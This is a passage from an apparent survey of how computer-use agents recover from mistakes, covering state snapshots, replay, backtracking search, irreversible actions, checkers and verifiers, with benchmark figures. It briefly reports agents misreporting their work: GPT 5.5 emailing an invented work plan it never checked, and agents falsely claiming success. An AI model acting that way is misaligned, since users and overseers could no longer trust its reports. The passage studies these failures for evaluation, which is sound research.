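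Developers who control the machine can save its entire state. In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) do this to collect training runs in specialised desktop software. Since snapshots take up space, they save only some states, favouring early ones and those where the screen changed a lot. To reach any other state, their program loads the nearest earlier snapshot and replays the remaining actions, checking the screen after each one and retrying a failed step up to ten times. Even snapshots of the whole virtual machine did not reliably restore its usual graphics system, so they had to use a different one.

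*PrecogUI* makes clear that the screenshots it stores cannot replace a snapshot of the device's state. Its agent restores a true checkpoint only in phone emulators that offer one. Otherwise it presses Back, Close or Home, and restarts the task if that fails. On three sets of phone tasks, the agent needed some form of recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of runs, and it resumed without a restart in about 70% of those.

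Replaying from the start takes at most as many actions as the run has taken so far. It becomes impractical only for a program that returns to earlier states repeatedly. The total grows with the square of the run's length, so revisiting every state this way takes 136 actions for a 16-step run and 45,150 for a 300-step run.

Replay also assumes that the software responds the same way twice. Bang and colleagues tested this while preparing test cases for *Lost in Recovery*. They took successful runs on virtual machines, repeated the identical actions three times with a ten-second pause after each, and kept only the runs that succeeded every time. This eliminated about a third of their candidate test cases, including 82% of the OSWorld cases for one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Replay is harder still on live websites, because nobody can reset them to the starting point.

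### State that no screenshot shows

The screen can look the same as it did in an earlier state even when the agent hasn't fully returned to that state. Bang and colleagues give the example of a hidden configuration file that has changed while the screenshot looks the same. An agent that compares the two screenshots would wrongly conclude that it had returned to the earlier state.

Part of the hidden state is on other people's computers. Restoring an agent's checkpoint does not generally restore payment systems, mailboxes or remote databases, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on agent rollback. A partial rollback can be worse than none, because the local and remote states then no longer match. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves local and remote state together. In its example, an agent creates a file and updates a database after the last checkpoint, and a rollback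 has to undo both changes while keeping the software installed before that checkpoint.

If a harness restores the computer to an earlier state but not the agent's history, the agent may act as if the lost work were still there. If the harness also cuts the history back to the same point, the agent loses its record of why the first attempt failed and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and the computer together, and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

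### A test of true restoration

Bang and colleagues needed a test that would catch hidden changes without listing every file and setting. Theirs is that two states are the same if the same later actions lead to the same outcome. Suppose the original run passed through state $s_k$ and then took actions $a_k, \dots, a_T$. An agent drifts away and returns to some state $\hat{s}$. If $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the computer's response to an action, the strict form of the test is

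$$\mathcal{T}(\hat{s}, a_k) = s_{k+1}.$$

Checking every intermediate state would require a separate answer key for each, so they run all the remaining actions and let the task's own checker, $\Phi$, judge the end:

$$\Phi\big(\mathcal{T}(\cdots \mathcal{T}(\hat{s}, a_k) \cdots, a_T)\big) = 1.$$

The screen must also match the original screenshot, with a similarity of at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

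This test is stricter than an ordinary user would be in one respect, because the replayed clicks go to fixed positions. The replay can fail if a window has moved slightly, even though a live agent would have clicked elsewhere. The test is also more lenient in that it detects a hidden change only if the change affects what the checker examines, so an agent that overwrote an unrelated file along the way would pass.

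To create states that need restoring, the researchers collected each agent's own successful runs and filtered them by the triple replay. They picked a target step in each run, replayed the run up to it, and told a copy of the same model to push the task off course for one step, or for five in the harder version. (GPT-5.4 got two steps in the easier version because it tended to use the first to take a screenshot.) The agent under test then had up to ten steps to restore the target state. A program then replayed the rest of the original run from wherever the agent had stopped.

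Most agents faced 120 such states on OSWorld and 50 to 70 on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of Windows tasks. These mistakes were planted, unlike those in Hu and colleagues' takeover tests, and were only a few steps old. They are useful for testing whether an agent can go back, but are poor evidence of how often it notices its own errors.

Twelve people judged whether states had been restored in cases where the full test and an alternative disagreed. They sided with the full test 82% of the time against a version without the screenshot comparison, 63% against a version without the replay, and 54% against GPT-5.4 acting as judge. The last figure, based on 50 cases, is barely distinguishable from chance. The human judges worked from screenshots and records of actions, so they could only infer hidden changes. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the screenshot comparison than for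 the replay.

### Left to continue, or told to go back

The researchers compared two conditions. In the first, the agent kept working on its task from the disturbed state, with its full history and no hint that anything was wrong. In the second, they told the agent to return to the earlier state and showed it a screenshot of that state. Most versions of the second condition also included a record or summary of how the run had reached that state.

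Agents restored the earlier state more often when told to go back, by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the Linux and Windows tasks. Without that instruction, they rarely restored it. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-source agent in the study, did so in under 1% of cases on average. The table shows the percentage of cases in which agents restored the state without being told to, in a repeat of the OSWorld test with different step limits.

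| Agent | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

For the three agents that recover best, the rate falls as the step limit rises. Bang and colleagues read this as a sign that extra steps don't help. A simpler explanation is that the test checks the agent's final state. An agent that reverses the disturbance in its first two steps and then continues the task has left the earlier state by step 10, so it fails the test.

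The same feature of the test limits how far the low figures generalize. An agent that types in the wrong box can click the right one and type again without recreating the earlier screen. Duan and colleagues would count that as a repair, so their much higher repair rate is consistent with these results if agents usually fix mistakes this way.

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to go back, because an instruction brings it out. But the instruction also tells the agent that something is wrong, shows it the right state and removes the competing goal of finishing the task. An agent working on its own has to notice the error and identify the right state itself, and the size of the gain from the instruction doesn't show which of these it was failing to do.

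The instruction helped EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B less than the general-purpose models. The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward made these two agents worse at undoing changes. That may be right, but each agent was tested on states from tasks it had completed, so the agents faced different tests. More than a third of EvoCUA-32B's OSWorld states came from presentation software and none from Chrome, while a quarter of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's came from Chrome. With the instruction and a summary of the history, EvoCUA-32B restored at most 4.4% of one-step disturbances on OSWorld, whatever its sampling settings, but 14% to 20% on Windows, where nearly half of its states came from the file manager.

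### Whether going back finishes more tasks

The case for going back is strongest when the return is perfect. Bang and colleagues took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed, had another model mark the step where each went wrong, and restarted the agent from an earlier point by replaying its own actions. Resuming just before the error, from a random step before it, or from a step that a model chose all beat starting again from the beginning. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two tries and shrank as it got up to five. Since even a random earlier step helped, much of the benefit probably comes from keeping work that was already right. (In AndroidFlux, an experiment with phone agents, rewinding helped early failures most, while a supplied corrective action did more for late ones.)

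The gain mostly disappears when the agent has to get back to the earlier state itself. The researchers ran whole OSWorld tasks with a detector, based on the model Qwen3.6-Plus, that checked every step for errors. When the detector flagged an error, it picked a step to return to, and a copy of the agent had up to ten steps to get there. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the spread over two runs.

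| Agent | Without going back | With going back | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 | −3.33 |

Every change in the table is about the size of the spread or smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain would be fewer than six tasks even on all 369 in OSWorld, and the researchers left some out. With two runs per condition, none of the four results is firm, including the losses. The runs with recovery also had an advantage, because steps spent going back did not count towards the agent's 50-step limit.

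The clearest gain came from a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, with three runs per condition. When the agent saw its history only up to the target step, its success rate rose from 39.38% to 44.26%, with spreads of 1.17 and 1.90. The other three versions gained between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

Going back can do harm when the agent only partly restores the earlier state. In one run, an agent trying to align text on a slide returned to what looked like the right screen, with the pointer on the alignment button, and clicked the button without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the font menu that should have been open, and the agent scrolled as if the menu were still there. The harness may have contributed to the second kind of error. After each attempt to go back, it cut the agent's history to the target step and added a note that the environment had been recovered,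 whether or not it had.

### Search with backtracking

Going back is also useful to an agent that isn't sure it has made a mistake, because it can try a route, judge the result and return to try another. In 2024, Koh and colleagues built an early agent that does this for web tasks. It asks GPT-4o for the next action 20 times and keeps the five most common answers. It tries these on the site itself, and GPT-4o scores each page the agent explores as a success, a failure or a step towards success. The agent then continues from the most promising page, which often means going back. After exploring up to 20 pages, it commits to the best one.

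On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of websites, search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4%. Better scoring would have raised it further. In a subset of 200 tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 37.0% with search guided by GPT-4o's scores, and 43.5% with search guided by the benchmark's own evaluation. Search took up to 20 times as many calls to the model. Current agents achieve far higher success rates, so the method is now of more interest than the results.

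An agent that always moves to the highest-scoring page often jumps between pages, because a page on the right route may not look promising until the end. Zhang, Fang and colleagues instead have the model decide after each action whether to go back, and to which page. With Llama-3.3-70B on WebVoyager's live websites, their agent averaged 3.2 returns per task and completed 44.3% of tasks, while the score-based search averaged 5.3 returns and completed 39.8%. An agent that never made such returns completed 38.1%.

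In *BEAP-Agent*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) brought the idea to desktop software, which has no page addresses to reload. They noticed that when an agent recognises an error, the cause is often several steps back, so reversing only the last action doesn't help. Their system follows one route as far as it will go before trying the next. A planner, GPT-4o, breaks the task into subtasks, and a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, clicks and types. After each action a tracker, also GPT-4o, updates the subtask list and decides whether to continue, stop or go back. To go back, the small model works out the reversing actions from the history, and the tracker checks whether they worked. The planner then writes a new plan that avoids the failed route.

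Lu and colleagues' system went back to an earlier state in 35.8% of OSWorld tasks, or about 132 of 369. Of its attempts, 65.5% reached a valid state, taking 2.72 steps on average, and the success rate in Chrome was more than 80%. The system completed 28.2% of tasks with backtracking and 26.3% without it, a difference of about seven tasks. Lu and colleagues report no spread between runs, and repeated OSWorld runs in Bang and colleagues' study varied by 0.6 to 4.4 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The 65.5% was also measured against a much easier standard than Bang and colleagues' test, because the tracker judged from the screen and the history whether the state was usable.

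Dihan and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the next action well matters more than how the agent returns to an earlier state. They added features one at a time to a GPT-4o web agent and tested it on 155 tasks. Without search, the agent completed 85. Adding a basic search with backtracking cut that to 80, and safer return points didn't change it. A better rule for choosing which action to try next raised the total to 91, and rehearsing each return in a second tab raised it to 93.

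### Actions the agent can't take back

An agent that searches by trying routes on a real website may place an order along the way. Koh and colleagues propose barring such actions from the search, but many tasks require one. Dihan and colleagues' agent postpones them. Before acting, it treats most button clicks, and presses of the Enter key, as possibly permanent. After acting, it inspects the browser's traffic, because requests that only fetch data are usually harmless, while those that submit or delete data usually aren't. Once it confirms a permanent change, it discards all earlier states as return points and starts a new search from the current state.

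Only about 37% of the actions it flagged in advance turned out to be permanent. That is tolerable if the agent just postpones the flagged actions, but having a person approve each one, the safeguard OpenAI trained into its first agent, would be tiresome.

Yang and colleagues sort actions by what can be done afterwards:

- **Reversible:** the agent can undo the action completely, such as by clearing a draft nobody has sent.
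- **Compensatable:** the effect remains, but a second action can counter it, such as a message cancelling a mistaken announcement.
- **Irreversible:** nothing the agent does will restore the earlier state, as with a completed payment or a deleted archive.

In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague an invented work plan. This email belongs in the middle group because the agent could send a correction, but the recipient would still have the first email and might have acted on it.

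TaskVM, a prototype, keeps a list of the actions it has carried out. When a user asks to go back, it reverses the actions it can, sends compensating messages for some of the others, and marks the rest as permanent so that the user doesn't rely on undoing them. In a small test, it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5 trials. Those agents had no restore function, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of having one than for how well TaskVM's works.

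Tests of recovery mostly avoid actions that can't be undone. *PrecogUI* excluded purchases and messages from its evaluation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still. It also reports that the test sets where rollback is most needed don't score it.

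*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where an agent can no longer fully return to an earlier state. It defines harm recovery as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer, because there is usually more than one safe state. If an agent has installed a malicious update, it could kill the offending process, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. The quickest option may leave something malicious behind, while the most thorough one destroys a lot of other work.

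Li and colleagues had 230 annotators compare 1,130 pairs of recovery plans on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's choices. The annotators tended to favour quick, narrowly aimed plans over comprehensive ones, but they often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.15 out of 1). The researchers interpret this as a real difference in values, though some of it could be noise, since the annotators were judging written plans for imaginary incidents.

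BackBench contains 50 tasks in which a computer-use agent has already done damage and has 15 or 50 steps to deal with it. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data to a company's public chat channel instead of the private accounting one. The agent can't undo the exposure to colleagues who have already read the data, but a good response is to delete the message, check who still has access to the file, repost it in the right place and tell the people affected.

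Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled these tasks better when it drafted ten plans and a small model trained on the annotators' preferences picked one. People preferred the result to the unaided model's about 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when GPT-4.1 picked the plan using a written list of the eight qualities. These are comparisons between agents, so they don't show how often the harm was repaired. The researchers also told the agent at the start that harm had occurred. Without being told, an agent might not notice that its message went to the public channel, and so would have no reason to delete it.

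## Reflection and verification loops

Since agents often miss their own mistakes, developers add checks that don't depend on the agent noticing them unprompted. A check may be a fixed rule, a second model that reviews the work, or an instruction to look again. The software around a model can greatly improve recovery. In AndroidFlux, the MobileRun framework raised one model's recovery rate from 27.5% to 67.5%.

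### Four kinds of check

A check can come before an action, after it, at intervals during the run, or when the agent is about to report that it has finished. The timing determines what evidence is available and which mistakes the check can catch.

| Check | What it sees | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The planned action and the current screen or files | A wrong target, a missing precondition, an order with the wrong quantity | Actions that look right but rest on a misread fact |
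| After an action | The screens before and after | Missed clicks, text in the wrong box, pages that didn't load | A wrong record that opens normally |
| At intervals | A stretch of steps, or the result of a subtask | Loops, settings switched on and off again, half-finished subtasks | Permanent damage since the last check |
| Before declaring the task done | The result, ideally including saved files | Unsaved work, missing items, false claims of success | Mistakes that are no longer repairable |

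Checks before an action matter most when the action could do damage without warning. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates clean failures, in which the harness blocks an action or the action has no effect, from silent failures, in which the action takes effect but does the wrong thing. The agent can retry after a clean failure, but later checks can miss a silent one because a test that doesn't cover the damaged part will still pass. The paper proposes locking in the intended target before anything runs and blocking any action that doesn't match it.

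The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) checks every action that would change the computer's state before running it. The paper argues that this also does the job of checking afterwards. The plan for each action assumes that the previous one worked, so if a click had no effect, the check on the next action will find the assumption false. The system finds the mistake one step late, but the check uses a screenshot that the next action needs anyway. The argument depends on the plan stating everything the next action assumes. The system can also miss a failure whose effect doesn't matter until much later, because the next action may not depend on it, or a failure in the last action of a run, because no check follows it.

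A check after an action usually compares two screenshots. The step verifier in *EchoPath* (2026) sorts outcomes into succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked, so it doesn't have to treat a slow page as a failure. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which is for phones, generates conditions that should hold before and after each action, then checks whether the action had its intended effect and whether it was a valid step towards the goal. The agent that opened the 2023 tax return would have passed the first test, and only the second could have caught its mistake.

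Liu and colleagues describe an agent that reasoned it should drag a brightness slider left but then dragged it right. Unless something catches the mismatch, the wrong action enters the history and can mislead the agent's later reasoning.

Some mistakes show up only across several steps. If an agent switches a setting on and later clicks the switch again, each click works as intended, but the setting ends up off. The reviewer in *OS-Themis* (2026) scans a run for such reversals, for extra clicks that overshoot a count, and for steps that undo finished work. *StructAgent* (2026) checks the files, apps or browser state between subtasks, using read-only commands so the check can't alter what it inspects. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, in which the harness reminds the agent to check its recent changes before it makes more.

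The final check guards against stopping too early, which was the root cause of 10.8% of the failures Hu and colleagues studied. *VLAA-GUI* accepts a task as done only when every success criterion has specific visible evidence. Yang and colleagues also require evidence that the agent made the change itself, so a setting that was already right doesn't count as its work. Their verifier then checks that fields the agent should have left alone haven't changed.

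Designers also have to decide how much of the agent's reasoning the checker should see. Yang and colleagues show it none, and the critic in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) gets the screenshots and the list of actions but no reasoning. Withholding the reasoning makes sense because it may contain the misreading that caused the mistake, and the checker could adopt it. The checker still needs the actions, though. When GPT 5.5 emailed an invented work plan, the email looked fine, and a checker could tell only from the list of actions that the agent had never opened the project document.

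### BacktrackAgent, an early design

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *BacktrackAgent*, describe a phone agent from Xiaomi that checks its work after every action. It has four modules:

- **Generator:** proposes the next action from the task, the current page, the possible actions on that page and the actions so far.
- **Verifier:** applies two fixed rules. The action must be valid, and the page must change afterwards unless the task is complete.
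- **Judger:** a trained model that looks at the pages before and after the action and decides whether the action helped with the task.
- **Reflector:** writes a replacement if the verifier or the judger objects, taking into account all the failed attempts at this step.

The cycle repeats until both checks pass or the reflector has tried three times.

In one example, the user wants a route to a nearby restaurant in Baidu's map app. The agent opens the route search, and the action passes both the verifier and the judger. It then clicks on saved addresses by mistake. The verifier passes this action because the page changes, but the judger flags it because saved addresses don't help with the task. The reflector goes back to the search page and types "nearby restaurant" as the destination instead. Results appear, and the agent picks the parking lot of the Lake View Restaurant, gets a route and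 stops. The judger accepted the parking lot, which is probably close enough to be useful but isn't quite what the user asked for.

The test used Mobile3M, a recorded map of app pages, so the agent could return to the previous page without undoing anything. On a live phone, every method of going back can fail.

BacktrackAgent completed 54.1% of the Mobile3M tasks, compared with 46.5% for ReachAgent, the best earlier system. Without the checks, BacktrackAgent completed 48.5%, which is a cleaner baseline for measuring their effect. Nearly all of the gain from the checks came from the judger. With only the fixed rules, the agent completed 48.8%, because such rules catch only actions that are invalid or do nothing, and a trained agent takes few of those.

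The judger also needed to see the action's result. When the researchers showed it the page from before the action, with a mark where the agent would click, instead of the page that followed, the gain from checking shrank from 5.7 points to 0.7. That suggests a model judging an action from the current screen alone would catch few mistakes, at least at this size (7 billion parameters).

About 195 of every 1,000 actions on Mobile3M were wrong. The checks flagged 85 of these and missed 110. They also flagged 28 of the 805 correct actions. The reflector then fixed 24 of the wrong actions and made 8 of the correct ones wrong, for a net reduction of 16 mistakes. Wu, Gao and colleagues give a repair rate of 38.9%, but that figure includes correct actions that the reflector left alone. The reflector fixed 28% of the wrong actions that the checks flagged.

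Making sixteen fewer mistakes per 1,000 actions is a small improvement, but it compounds over the average task's 4.8 steps. It should raise task completion by about a tenth, which is most of the gain the researchers measured.

The checks roughly doubled the time per step, from 1.0 to 1.9 seconds. BacktrackAgent was also slightly worse than ReachAgent at typing, because a page barely changes after the agent types something and the reflector tended to replace the right search term with words from the task.

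### LongHorizonUI, a 2026 design

*LongHorizonUI* (Kang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines three of the four kinds of check in one system, built for phone apps and games with tasks of at least 15 steps. First, a module detects the icons and text on the screen and numbers each element, so the agent can refer to "element 14" instead of guessing coordinates.

At every step, the model must fill in a fixed form that covers whether the last action had the expected result, whether the important information on the screen fits the goal, and why the model chose a particular element. Before the harness acts, the system confirms that the element is on the screen and that the action matches the task description.

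The system first clicks the centre of the numbered element. If that doesn't work, it clicks a random point inside the element, and then fixed screen coordinates with a small random shift. After every click, a model checks a screenshot to judge whether it worked. If all three attempts fail, the agent replans that part of the task, and if it's still stuck, the system returns to the last snapshot from when the task was on track.

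According to Kang and colleagues, the system returned to a snapshot in 12% to 19% of runs, and about 70% of those runs recovered. Fewer than 3% of runs needed a complete restart.

On its own test set, where tasks average 22 steps, LongHorizonUI succeeded on 85.3% of tasks in ordinary apps when given detailed instructions, 6.1 points more than UI-TARS-1.5. With only a high-level goal, it succeeded on 52.3%, a lead of 30.5 points. The second gap doesn't show how much error recovery contributed, because LongHorizonUI also reads the screen differently from UI-TARS. The 70% figure may likewise overstate the benefit of rollback, because some of those runs might have recovered without one.

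The design handles missed clicks well, but its three ways of clicking all aim at the same element, so they can't help an agent that has chosen the wrong element. Catching that mistake depends on the form, which the same model fills in.

### When false alarms cost more than they save

If an agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 steps, a checker that catches 80% of mistakes but wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would raise, on average, 8 true alarms and 4.5 false ones (5% of 90). More than a third of its alarms would be false.

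Whether this checker helps depends on what happens after an alarm. Let $p$ be the agent's mistake rate, $h$ the share of mistakes the checker catches, and $f$ the share of good steps it flags. Let $r$ be the share of flagged mistakes that the agent then repairs, and $s$ the share of flagged good steps that it spoils. The checker reduces the number of mistakes only if

$$p\,h\,r > (1-p)\,f\,s.$$

In BacktrackAgent, $r$ and $s$ were both about 28%. The table uses that value for both, with the checker above, over 100 steps by agents of different quality.

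| Mistakes without the checker | True alarms | False alarms | Mistakes fixed | Good steps spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 fewer |
| 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 more |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 more |

With these numbers, the checker helps an agent that makes more than about 6 mistakes per 100 steps and does more harm than good for a more reliable one. As agents make fewer mistakes, a checker that once helped can therefore become harmful unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

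False alarms also waste steps. If each alarm adds five steps, the 4.5 false alarms add 22.5, which could push a run over its step limit.

A stronger agent would probably do better than the figures in the table, because it can look again and decide that nothing is wrong. In that case $s$ is close to zero and a false alarm only wastes time. BacktrackAgent's reflector learned to do this to some extent from training examples in which the flagged action was correct, and it left 72% of the wrongly flagged actions unchanged.

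The harm from a checker's errors also depends on the action. Before an agent places an order, a false alarm causes a brief delay, while a missed mistake could cost money, so even a checker that often raises false alarms is worth having. After the order has gone through, a false alarm might lead the agent to order again.

Checking every step equally is wasteful. A checker that compares two screenshots at each of 300 steps would read 600,000 to 1.08 million image tokens, by Anthropic's estimate of screenshot size. *Coati* (2026) checks some steps more than others, since a simple tap needs less scrutiny than an action the agent can't undo. It relies on evidence from the phone itself wherever it can, such as whether the text at the target changed, and uses a model only to interpret that evidence.

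### Stepping in or waiting

Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because agents repair many mistakes without help. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, to distinguish these mistakes from the ones that need attention. It combines a component that learns from past runs which situations agents tend to recover from with a language model that assesses how hard the current mistake looks. ReCoF uses a different threshold for each agent.

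Agents failed to repair 94 of the 238 mistakes in the test. Based on the published rates, ReCoF would have intervened about 95 times, catching about 65 of these 94 mistakes and missing the other 29 or so. Intervening on every mistake would have caught all 94 but interrupted the agents unnecessarily 144 times.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how disruptive an interruption is. The study doesn't settle this because it only predicted when help would be needed, without providing any. ReCoF also starts from mistakes that people had already identified. In a live run, something else would first have to detect the mistake, and its errors would add to ReCoF's.

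A simpler policy is to wait a few steps. The typical repair on desktop tasks took two steps, so a checker could wait that long and raise an alarm only if the problem remained. Waiting would be a bad idea if the agent's next action could not be undone.

### What help an agent needs

A checker that steps in has to tell the agent something, and *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured how useful different kinds of help are. The agents it tested called software tools directly rather than working on a screen. Their tasks included handling phone-service and banking requests for a simulated user and managing data across personal apps.

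The researchers collected 129 errors that ten models had made by themselves. For example, an agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line got a message that the change had succeeded. Twelve models then took over from the point just after each error, under four conditions. In the first, they got no help. In the second, they got a notice that an earlier action was wrong, and in the third, they also learned which one. In the fourth, they got a repair plan describing what the action had changed and, where the researchers had verified one, a way to undo it.

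Full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. If there was a user, the agent also had to tell them about the error. The table gives the percentage of runs.

| Help | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
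| Location | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol performed best, though it faced only 75 of the 129 errors, while most of the other models faced all of them. For nearly every model, being told that something was wrong, or even exactly what was wrong, made almost no difference. This suggests that checkers that only flag errors will do little to help agents recover. Even when the wrong step has been identified, the agent still has to work out what that step changed and how to reverse it.

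Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the errors could be corrected and 15 could not, and left the rest as unknown. Low scores in the table therefore partly reflect errors that could not be corrected. Even on the correctable errors in the two task sets that every model attempted, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time with a written plan.

Correcting an error was quite separate from finishing the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors in the phone-service and banking tasks but never fully recovered. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the error in place, and a duplicate payment remained in some of them. Agents also undid their own corrections. In one task set, agents with a plan fixed the error in 84 runs but later undid the fix in 13 of them.

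Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol needed 21 model calls for each full recovery from a fixable error, and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415.

Dokme and colleagues also followed 30 of the original runs state by state to see when repair became impossible. They could identify the moment in nine cases. In all nine, the wrong action itself made repair impossible, so only a check before the action could have helped. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended.

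*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines which help to give an agent after a failure. Many systems respond to any failure with the same bundle of manuals, examples and advice to reflect. The paper argues that much of this won't fit the problem, that irrelevant instructions can mislead an agent, and that all of it takes time.

Their method, DARC, runs an agent on practice tasks and identifies the most common kind of failure. It keeps only the remedies suited to that failure and tries out short sequences of them on training tasks. Each sequence $\pi$ gets the score

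$$J(\pi) = \text{success}(\pi) - \lambda \max(0, \text{cost}(\pi) - \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the cost of an ordinary attempt and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise anything beyond it. The best sequence then stays fixed. In a simulated household, where agents often tried impossible actions, the remedy was a guard that blocks those actions. In the personal-app tasks it was better instructions for the apps, and in a financial task with strict formatting it was a suitable number of worked examples.

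DARC did better on average than both the unaided agents and the broad bundles, with fewer steps or less retrieved material. The diagnosis may not explain all of the improvement, because in the household tasks a search through every available remedy without diagnosis reached the same accuracy. There, the diagnosis mainly shortened the search.

DARC has not been tested on graphical interfaces, where two of its assumptions would be hard to meet. It tries the next remedy only after the test's own checker marks the last one as failed, and in the household tasks it can reset the environment between attempts. Agents on a live website have no official checker, so they would need another way to verify their work, and they usually can't reset the site.

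### How accurate the verifiers are

Systems for judging whole runs have become much better at spotting failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier for web tasks. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. Other verifiers look at the last few screenshots or a single large batch, so they can easily miss a brief but decisive moment.

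*VeriCUA*, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, can also inspect the computer after the agent has finished. It does not accept the agent's report of success as evidence. A screenshot can show edited text that was never saved, so confirming the save means checking the file. VeriCUA marks a requirement as met only if it finds direct evidence in a lasting record, such as a file or database. Marking a requirement as unmet requires two separate checks that agree. Otherwise it may decline to judge.

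The table shows two kinds of error as percentages. Rosset and colleagues compared verdicts with human labels, while VeriCUA's verdicts were compared with those of each test set's official checker.

| Verifier | Runs | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 140 web runs | 1 | 32 |
| Universal Verifier | 106 web runs | 8 | 31 |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 140 web runs | 10 | 44 |
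| WebJudge, with GPT-5.2 | 140 web runs | 7 | 57 |
| VeriCUA | AndroidWorld (phones) | 8 | 12 |
| VeriCUA | OSWorld | 14 | 29 |
| VeriCUA | ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 5 | 40 |

VeriCUA may accept failed runs less often than measured, because official checkers sometimes fail runs that really succeeded. In a separate test on recorded runs, a second AI model, judging blind, reviewed cases where VeriCUA's verdict suggested the reference label was wrong. It agreed with VeriCUA in 63% of them, most clearly on OSWorld. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of agents' false reports of success.

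Rosset and colleagues credit the improvement to the design of their Universal Verifier, not its underlying model. Giving the older judges a newer model raised their overall agreement with people only modestly, which supports this claim. On the 140 runs, however, the newer model accounted for most of the reduction in failures accepted as successes. WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% of failures with GPT-4o and 10% with GPT-5.2, compared with 1% for the Universal Verifier.

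Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. On the 106 runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When the annotators saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The smaller audit in *ANCHOR* (2026) found that an automatic verifier agreed with human judges on 87 of 100 runs. Verifiers are also less accurate on difficult cases. VeriCUA correctly judged 87.2% of recorded runs in one collection but only 70.4% of the hard ones.

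These verifiers are strict, which suits measuring agents or selecting good runs for training. In a live loop, though, each success they reject is a false alarm. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and a final check has the Universal Verifier's error rates on the 106 runs. The check would send back about 18 of the 20 failures, but also 25 of the 80 successes. More than half of its objections would be wrong, and each wrong one could lead the agent to change work it had already finished correctly. One agent in *OS-Marathon* removed a set of correct receipts this way.

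VeriCUA can abstain, which reduces this risk because a harness could treat an abstention differently from a rejection, though the table counts both as rejections. On OSWorld it judged 78% of runs and was right on 88.7% of those. It could leave the other 22% to the user, who may be able to tell quickly whether the work is done.

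## Training agents on mistakes and repairs

Small agents often respond poorly when an outside check points out a mistake. In tests reported in *CANDID*, after a loop detector interrupted a small agent, it returned to the same kind of action or the same target 64.3% of the time, and 92.8% of these runs still failed. When a verifier rejected the agent's claim to have finished, 75.9% of the runs failed anyway. The alternative is to train the model itself on runs that contain mistakes and repairs.

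### What clean demonstrations leave out

Developers usually teach a model to operate software by imitation. They collect runs that people or stronger agents completed, then adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the recorded action at each step. If $u$ is the instruction, $h$ the history so far, $o$ the current screen and $a$ the recorded reasoning and action, training minimises

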